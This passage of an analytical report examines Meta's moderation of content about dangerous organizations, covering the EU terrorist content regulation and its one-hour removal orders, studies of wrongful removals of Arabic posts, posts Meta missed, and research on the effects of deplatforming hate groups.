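### The EU's definition of terrorist content

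European law takes a different starting point. Regulation 2021/784, which has applied since June 7, 2022, covers companies that store users' content and make it available to the public in the EU, wherever the company is based. It defines terrorist content as material that does at least one of the following:

- incites people to commit terrorist offences, for example by glorifying terrorist acts, and so creates a danger that somebody will commit one;
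- solicits a person or group to commit or contribute to a terrorist offence;
- solicits people to take part in the activities of a terrorist group;
- gives instructions on weapons or other methods for committing terrorist offences;
- threatens to commit a terrorist offence.

The compliment about the clinics does none of these things. Even "The River Brigade was right to bomb the barracks" would qualify as incitement only if it advocated terrorist offences and created a danger that someone would commit one. Meta removes the sentence as glorification whether or not it creates such a danger.

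The regulation does not treat material as terrorist content if people publish it for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism. It also excludes polemical or controversial views in a public debate. Authorities must assess the true purpose, so a recruiter can't avoid the rules by calling his channel a news agency. A newspaper's report on the Taliban's schools would be outside the definition, whereas Meta may remove it if the purpose seems unclear.

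The regulation's preamble lists the wording, the context and the potential for harm as factors to consider. Whether the material comes from a person or group on the EU's terrorism list is still an important factor too. The EU publishes that list, so users can at least check whether a group is on it before praising it.

### One hour to remove a post

A national authority that finds terrorist content can send the company hosting it a removal order, which must identify the material and give reasons. The company must then take the material down or block it throughout the EU within one hour. If the authority has never sent that company an order, it must normally explain the procedure at least 12 hours in advance. A company that persistently fails to comply can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

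An authority can send an order to a company based in another country. If a French authority sends one to a company based in Ireland, the Irish authority has 72 hours to check whether the order seriously or manifestly violates the regulation or fundamental rights. If it does, the order loses its effect and the company must restore the post. The company and the person who posted the material can both ask for this check, and they can also go to court.

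The main weakness of the review is that it comes after the removal. A company can find and delete a post within an hour, but it can hardly establish in that time whether a Syrian channel belongs to a militia or to people filming the militia. It also risks a fine for keeping the post up but no comparable penalty for deleting it. The argument for the one-hour deadline is that attack footage and calls to violence spread fastest in the first hours, so a slower procedure would accomplish little.

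Companies must keep removed terrorist content for six months, in case somebody challenges the removal or the authorities need it to investigate terrorism. This partly addresses the loss of war crimes evidence from Syria, but six months is short for a war crimes case. The duty also concerns terrorist offences rather than the actions of a government's air force.

Authorities issued few removal orders at first. In a 2024 report on the regulation, the European Commission counted at least 349 orders from six member states by the end of 2023. Facebook alone removed over half a million posts in the EU under its own policy in six months of 2025, so almost none of its deletions can have resulted from removal orders.

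Under the regulation, if a service receives two or more final orders within a year, its national authority can also declare it exposed to terrorist content. The service must then take its own measures against such material, though the authority can't force it to use automated tools. Ireland's media regulator made this finding about TikTok, X and Instagram in November 2024. Two orders are very few for services of that size, so the finding gives little indication of how much terrorist content they host.

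European police can also ask a company to check a post against the company's own rules. The regulation still allows these requests, known as referrals, and companies don't have to act on them. Authorities can use referrals for posts that fall outside the regulation's narrower definition of terrorist content. No authority could lawfully order Meta to delete the compliment about the clinics as terrorist content, but police could refer it, and Meta could remove it as an unclear reference.

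## What studies show about errors and benefits

Only Meta can draw a random sample of the posts it removes under its dangerous organizations policy. Outside researchers have had to rely on users who come forward, leaked documents and a review that Meta commissioned. These sources point to many wrongful removals, especially of Arabic posts, but none gives a reliable error rate for the policy. The best evidence of benefits comes from two Meta employees, who studied what happened after Facebook removed the core members of several hate organizations.

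### 448 deleted Arabic posts

Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, compared Facebook's removals with the judgement of other Arabic speakers. On May 23, 2021, days after a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, they asked Arab users to submit posts that Facebook had deleted. They posted the request on one researcher's Facebook account, which had about 10,000 followers. They received 588 responses within two weeks and kept the 448 that gave the full text and enough detail about any picture or link.

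About 82% of the posts were about the conflict. The largest group, 41% of all posts, was about Hamas, other Palestinian armed or political groups, or figures such as Ahmed Yassin, who founded Hamas. Another 28% were about Jews or Zionists, and most of these were hostile.

The researchers then hired 106 online workers from Arab countries, and ten of them judged each post. The workers did not know that Facebook had removed the posts. They read an Arabic summary of Facebook's rules, decided whether each post broke any of them, and then said whether they personally would remove it. The researchers mixed in 50 test posts with obvious answers and replaced any worker who got fewer than 80% of them right.

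| | Does the post break the rules? | Would you remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all judgements that were "yes" | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| Posts with at least seven "yes" answers out of ten | 33% | 16% |
| Posts with at least seven "no" answers out of ten | 53% | 62% |
| Posts with ten "no" answers | 28% | 35% |

The 59% figure comes from people who answered a request only for deletions that had led to a penalty, so it is not Facebook's error rate for all Arabic removals. People who feel wronged are more likely to answer such a request, and 93% of the respondents called Facebook "highly biased". About 44% of respondents lived in Egypt and only 4% in Palestine.

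The researchers could not check the posts against Facebook's records. As a partial test, they published ten of the posts from a new account, and Facebook banned the account the next day. Two of the three researchers are Arabs who sympathize with the Palestinians, and the third is neutral. They disclosed this and published their data, so other people can judge the same posts.

The workers do not seem to have simply taken the Palestinian side. They usually recognized hate speech against Jews as a violation, and eight out of ten would have removed a post that said "God damn the Jews". Some also acknowledged that a post broke the rules even though they would have left it up.

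### The posts about Hamas

The workers disagreed with Facebook most often about posts that supported Palestinians or Palestinian armed groups. In one deleted post, a user asked God to have mercy on Ahmed Yassin and added "Palestine wins". None of the ten workers would have removed the post.

Facebook may still have been following its own rules. At the time it banned any positive remark about a Tier 1 entity, and a reviewer could have read the prayer as praise of Hamas's founder. The workers had only a one-sentence summary of this rule, which prohibited "supporting or praising" groups and individuals involved in terrorism, organized hatred and other violence. The summary didn't name any groups, so a worker who saw Hamas as a resistance movement could apply it conscientiously and find no violation.

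The disagreement over these posts therefore has at least three possible causes. Facebook may have misapplied its rule, the workers may not have known whom the rule covered, or the rule may have prohibited something that most Arabic speakers consider ordinary decency. Magdy and colleagues don't give separate results for the dangerous organizations rule, so the study can't show how much each contributed. Researchers could find out by giving new annotators the full definitions and the names of the groups.

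The study cannot show whether the problem is specific to Arabic, because all the annotators were Arabs and none of the posts came from the Israeli side. Users elsewhere might disagree with Facebook's decisions just as often.

About two thirds of the respondents had appealed, but only 16 got the penalty lifted. That is 3.6% of the whole sample, or roughly one in 19 of those who appealed. In the European Union in early 2025, Facebook restored 41 posts for every 100 appeals under its dangerous organizations policy. The gap between these two success rates probably exaggerates how much appeals have improved, because people whose posts Facebook had already restored had little reason to answer a request for deleted posts.

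### The 77% figure

Critics of Meta's Arabic moderation often cite a figure from internal documents that former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story, says moderators "flag inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77 percent of the time".

This probably means that somebody at Facebook checked a set of Arabic posts that moderators had treated as terrorism and found that 77% were harmless. Taken literally, it would mean that moderators flagged three quarters of all harmless Arabic posts, which can't be right. The story doesn't say how many posts the set contained, which countries they came from or when Facebook removed them.

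According to the same documents, Facebook was wrong in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. If 77% of all removals had been wrong, the rate among appeals would probably be even higher, because people who broke no rule have more reason to appeal. The two figures may cover different kinds of posts, since the appeals figure was not limited to terrorism, or the reviewers who heard the appeals may have repeated some of the original mistakes.

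The documents are more useful for explaining why the errors happened. Facebook relied too heavily on filters that produced many false positives. Most of its Arabic moderators were Moroccans, who struggled with some of the language's 30 or so dialects and at times used Google Translate. One document acknowledged "incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic" and said this kept users out of political speech. Facebook told the Associated Press that it had recruited more people who knew local dialects but had more work to do.

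These admissions are credible because Facebook's staff could see the removed posts. However, the staff were also asking for more money for Arabic moderation, which gave them a reason to stress its failures. The documents predate the war of May 2021, so the 77% figure does not apply to the current rule or software.

### The review that Meta commissioned

The Oversight Board's decision on the shared Al Jazeera post led to a fuller investigation by the consultancy BSR, which ran from September 2021 to April 2022. BSR published its findings in September 2022. Meta let BSR examine internal data and individual cases and interview staff.

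BSR found that in May 2021 Meta wrongly removed content and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew, especially under its policies on dangerous organizations and on violence and incitement. Meta wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic but missed more violations in Hebrew. Its software also flagged potential violations at a significantly higher rate in Arabic.

BSR traced much of the difference to how Meta had equipped itself for each language:

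- Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.
- The Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, which is less common than some others. They had also learned from the decisions of reviewers who did not always understand it.
- Meta may not have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the dialect.
- Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.
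- On peak days the number of cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language.

Meta's list of dangerous organizations made Palestinians more likely than Israelis to break the rule when they discussed their own politics, because Hamas governed Gaza and Meta had no exception for praising a listed group's work as a government. The US terrorism lists that Meta draws on also focus disproportionately on people and organizations that identify as Muslim. Civil society groups told BSR that Meta had not listed several violent extremist groups in Israel.

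Confusion between the Al-Aqsa Mosque and a listed group also hid posts that nobody had wrongly judged to break the rules. An employee of a Meta contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list and added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a block list, so Instagram users who searched for it could no longer find posts about the mosque. BSR recommended that Meta's own staff approve such additions.

BSR concluded that Meta's bias was unintentional. It found no evidence that employees wanted to harm or favour any group, but found that seemingly neutral policies affected Palestinians and other Arabic speakers differently. Wrongful strikes made this worse by reducing the reach of activists and journalists during the crisis, and the strikes remained on the accounts of users who did not appeal.

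BSR published no error rates because, it said, Meta's data was not good enough for formal disclosure. It also did not know how often Arabic and Hebrew posts actually broke the rules, so part of the difference in detection could come from what people posted. Meta paid for the review and supplied much of the evidence, which is a reason for some caution about the finding that the bias was unintentional but makes the unfavourable findings more credible.

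### Human Rights Watch's 1,050 cases

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Human Rights Watch publicly asked, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for evidence of online censorship of content about Israel and Palestine, whatever the user's viewpoint. By November 28 it had received 1,285 reports. It counted 1,050 of them as unjustified restrictions on peaceful speech. According to its report *Meta’s Broken Promises* (2023), 1,049 of these concerned support for Palestine and one support for Israel.

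That ratio is weak evidence of how Meta treats the two sides. Human Rights Watch says its request reached people in Israel, but Israelis may have been less likely to send it complaints. The organization warns that its cases don't necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship, and acknowledges that Meta left up a significant amount of pro-Palestinian content.

The collection can't provide an error rate either. Researchers excluded a case if they could not confirm that the post was peaceful, so the collection contains only restrictions that they considered wrong. It also covers much more than removals under the dangerous organizations policy. Some users lost features or attention from their followers without notice, and Instagram removed comments sharing Human Rights Watch's email address for reports.

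Human Rights Watch considered the dangerous organizations policy the main flaw in Meta's rules because it effectively banned many posts endorsing major Palestinian political movements. Its cases came from more than 60 countries, and most of the posts were in English, the language Meta should moderate best. A shortage of reviewers who understand Palestinian Arabic, part of BSR's explanation, can't account for errors in English posts, but a broad rule against praise could explain some of them.

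In over 300 cases, users provided evidence that they had been unable to appeal a restriction on their account. Any estimate of Meta's mistakes based on successful appeals would omit these cases.

### What Meta has changed since

Meta (2025) published its final update on BSR's 21 recommendations in December 2025. It said it had fully implemented 16, though that includes four it already considered done in September 2022.

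The most relevant change is a system Meta launched in November 2024 that sends Arabic content to the moderators most likely to understand its dialect. Meta expects it to reduce errors but gives no before-and-after figures. The system may matter less as Meta uses language models for more reviews, unless those models handle the dialects well.

Meta also reorganized the channel that selected civil society groups use to report problems, and said that this had already made its responses faster. These groups can bring a mistaken removal to someone who knows the region, but a shopkeeper without such contacts still depends on the ordinary appeal.

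Meta dropped BSR's recommendation to tell users who receive a strike how their post broke the rule, as well as which rule it broke. Meta said it already gave specific reasons in the vast majority of cases and that extending this to the remaining areas was not a priority. It named the dangerous organizations policy as one area where it would keep looking for improvements.

Meta still had not published how many posts it removed under its own rules after government requests, and described publishing that figure as a complex, long-term project. It had also refused from the start to fund public research into how counterterrorism law should shape platforms' policies. Lawfare reported that Meta preferred to rely on its own lawyers.

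BSR had also asked Meta to consider limiting the policy to support and representation, which would have ended the ban on praise. Meta instead narrowed that ban to glorification in 2023. No independent audit appears to have repeated BSR's work since then, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new definition and the new routing have reduced wrongful removals in Arabic.

### Posts that Meta missed

BSR found that praise of Hamas had stayed up in May 2021, including praise by Palestinian political authorities, and that incitement to violence against Israelis had stayed up too. It could not estimate how much of either there was, because Meta had no specific measure of missed violations.

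Meta missed more violations in Hebrew, but there are no figures for them, and any figures would understate the problem. A post that celebrates an extremist group's attack breaks the dangerous organizations policy only if Meta has listed the group or the attack. If Meta had left violent Israeli groups off its list, as civil society organizations said it had, praise of those groups would not have counted as a missed violation under this policy.

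BSR suspected a related gap in Meta's rules on praise of indiscriminate violence, meaning violence not aimed at any particular person or group, and asked Meta to consider a rule against such praise. In its 2022 response, Meta said its policies already covered praise of violence connected with dangerous organizations and individuals. That coverage does not extend to posts celebrating violence by people Meta has never listed.

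The Haugen documents describe missed violations in several countries. According to MPR News, Facebook never flagged anti-Muslim hate speech from a Hindu nationalist group in India because it lacked moderators and filters for Hindi and Bengali. In Afghanistan, Facebook had no list of local slurs to build a filter from. ISD's *The Facebook Papers* (2021), a notice from a research organization that studies extremism, blames faulty AI and too little Arabic monitoring for hate speech that Facebook missed in the Middle East.

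Facebook was therefore removing harmless Arabic posts while missing harmful ones. Moving a classifier's threshold would have reduced one of these errors and increased the other. Moderators who understood Arabic dialects and software that could process them could have reduced both, so spending on these is a better remedy than adjusting the threshold.

A much-quoted figure for missed violations comes from a whistleblower's complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Counter Extremism Project's *Facebook Spin Machine Goes Into Overdrive* repeats the allegation that Facebook removed only 38% of extremist content, although it had publicly claimed 99%. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns for stricter moderation, had not tested the allegation itself.

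Both percentages could be correct if the 99% was the share of removed content that Facebook found before anyone reported it, which is what Meta's published percentages for terrorism measure.

Other evidence consists of examples, such as CyberWell's collection of posts praising listed people and the two posts with South Africa's apartheid-era flag. These examples show that Meta misses violations, but not how many. To estimate the share it misses, researchers would need a random sample of posts about listed groups, including those nobody reported. Tonneau and colleagues built such a sample for hate speech on Twitter, but nobody has published one for this policy.

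### Removing hate organizations from Facebook

*Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) studied six operations against hate organizations that Meta had listed and banned. In each one, Facebook removed several hundred core members at once, so that no leaders remained to help the others regroup.

Thomas and Wahedi studied how removing members of the organizations affected the organizations' audiences. They counted a user as part of an audience if, in the month before the operation, the user had interacted with the removed members or seen more than four of their posts. They randomly sampled a tenth of each audience, 26,359 people in total, and tracked their daily activity for 44 days.

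Facebook removed the organizations on different dates, so the researchers could compare an audience that had just lost its organization with audiences whose organizations were still active on the same days. Comparing only the days before and after a removal would have been misleading, because the George Floyd protests began during the study and coincided with a spike in hateful content. The comparison between audiences assumes that they would otherwise have changed in similar ways, and the amount of hateful content they viewed had indeed followed similar trends before the first removals.

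The average member of these audiences saw 4.9 pieces of hateful content a day before the removals and nearly half a piece less afterward, a drop of about a tenth. Part of this drop was automatic, since the removed members could no longer post. But people also saw less hateful content from everybody else, which suggests that the audiences did not simply replace the missing posts with similar ones.

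The effect on what people wrote was weaker. They produced slightly less hateful content on average, but they also wrote less overall, so the share of hateful content did not change. They interacted less with other members of the same audience, a sign that the network around the organization was breaking up.

Casual viewers and devoted followers responded differently, which these averages don't show. People who had seen little of the organization's content viewed and posted less hateful content afterwards. At first, the quarter who had seen the most viewed and posted more hateful content and interacted more with each other. Within two months, this backlash had faded and they too were engaging less with hateful content.

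The finding about casual viewers is the most encouraging for Meta's policy, because those are the people an organization still has to persuade. Loyal members may follow a banned organization to other platforms, but people who saw its posts only because friends shared them may never notice that it is gone.

### How far the study can be trusted

Both researchers worked for Meta, which had an interest in showing that its operations succeeded. Their jobs also gave them daily records of what individual users saw, which outside researchers rarely get. They tested their results with several alternative statistical methods. The main findings held, but the backlash was less certain because it did not appear with one of these methods.

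Thomas and Wahedi used Meta's own hate speech classifier to identify hateful content. If followers switched to coded language after the removals, the classifier could have missed it, making the audience seem less hateful than it was. Thomas and Wahedi repeated the analysis with a list of slurs, slogans and organization names and got similar results, but such a list also misses new code words.

The researchers followed people for at most 73 days, and only on Facebook. Someone who stopped seeing an organization's posts there because they had joined its Telegram channel would count as a success. The operations targeted hate organizations, so the results may not apply to a drug cartel, or to an armed group like Hamas that governs territory and can reach people without Facebook.

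### Where banned users go

Studies of other bans suggest that some activity moves elsewhere. Parler, a social network popular on the American right, went offline from January 11 to February 25, 2021, after the Capitol riot. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, examined the activity of 112,705 people, weighted to represent American users. Rival services such as Gab and Rumble grew, and overall activity on fringe platforms increased while Parler was offline.

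Parler's closure, unlike Facebook's operations, left a whole community without its usual meeting place at once, so all of its users had a reason to look for a new one. The casual audience of a hate organization on Facebook still had their friends there and everything else they used the site for.

Some users banned from Twitter moved to Gettr, a social network popular on the American right. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) compares them with Gettr users who were still active on Twitter. Both groups had the same politically uniform audience on Gettr, but the banned users now depended entirely on fringe platforms, which the researchers warned can foster more radical ideas. The researchers studied only users who moved to Gettr, so they could not tell how many banned users gave up rather than move to another platform.

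An audience that shrinks after a ban may also become more extreme. *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (2022) summarizes earlier research, which found that banned users became less active on mainstream platforms but often moved to fringe ones and became more toxic there. The literature review in *No Easy Way Out* (2023) similarly found that bans reduced activity and toxicity on Twitter and Reddit but often left hate groups more radical.

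Well-known people who are banned seem to lose more of their audience than they regain by moving to other platforms. According to *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024), bans reduced the total online attention that influencers received. The effect on communities varies more. The same paper cites evidence that followers of QAnon, a conspiracy theory, withstood bans better than users of a Reddit forum devoted to mocking fat people.

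Migration is hard to measure because people rarely use the same name on two platforms. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) studies what users of Voat, a less moderated rival of Reddit, wrote about moving after Reddit acted against several communities. Its data could not show whether any particular user had moved. The paper found that talk of migration and activity on Voat did not always rise together, so an increase in posts about a mass move is poor evidence that one took place.

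There is less evidence on Islamic State than the policy's history would suggest. Thomas and Wahedi cite earlier research on Twitter, Reddit and Telegram in which removing users or communities reduced hate speech or shrank illicit communities. Telegram's daily counts of banned terrorist channels measure its effort, but they don't show how many readers Islamic State lost or how many of the banned channels replaced ones Telegram had closed the day before.

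### Why the benefits can't be set against the errors

The studies of benefits and the studies of errors examine different parts of the policy, so it is hard to tell from them whether it does more good than harm. Thomas and Wahedi tested the removal of several hundred organizers at a time, after investigators had gathered evidence on who belonged to the organization. Magdy and colleagues collected posts by ordinary users, most of whom had fewer than a thousand friends and followers.

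Thomas and Wahedi's results support banning an organization's members and closing their accounts. They do not show that removing a bystander's compliment or condolences adds to that benefit. Meta could stop removing prayers for Ahmed Yassin and still carry out every operation the researchers studied. Keeping only the bans on support and representation, as BSR suggested considering, would preserve the part of the policy with the best evidence.

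The ban on glorification may still be useful. Casual viewers may have seen less hate partly because Facebook also removed other people's praise of the banned organizations, which might otherwise have kept the audience together. The study can't test this, because the ban on praise applied both before and after each operation.

The results are also in different units. One study measures a drop of half a hateful post a day, averaged over an organization's audience. The others count deleted posts and restricted accounts. A restricted account might belong to a journalist in Gaza who can no longer broadcast live. Even if the error rate were known precisely, someone would have to decide how many such restrictions are acceptable in exchange for less hateful feeds for people elsewhere.

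To find out what the speech ban itself achieves, Meta would have to vary it while continuing to remove the organizations. It has done this a few times, most clearly in 2024, when it relaxed the rule on "shaheed". Meta could have checked whether people who saw the newly permitted posts became more likely to seek out a listed group's supporters. The Oversight Board's figures on that change count posts with many views but don't cover what the viewers did next.
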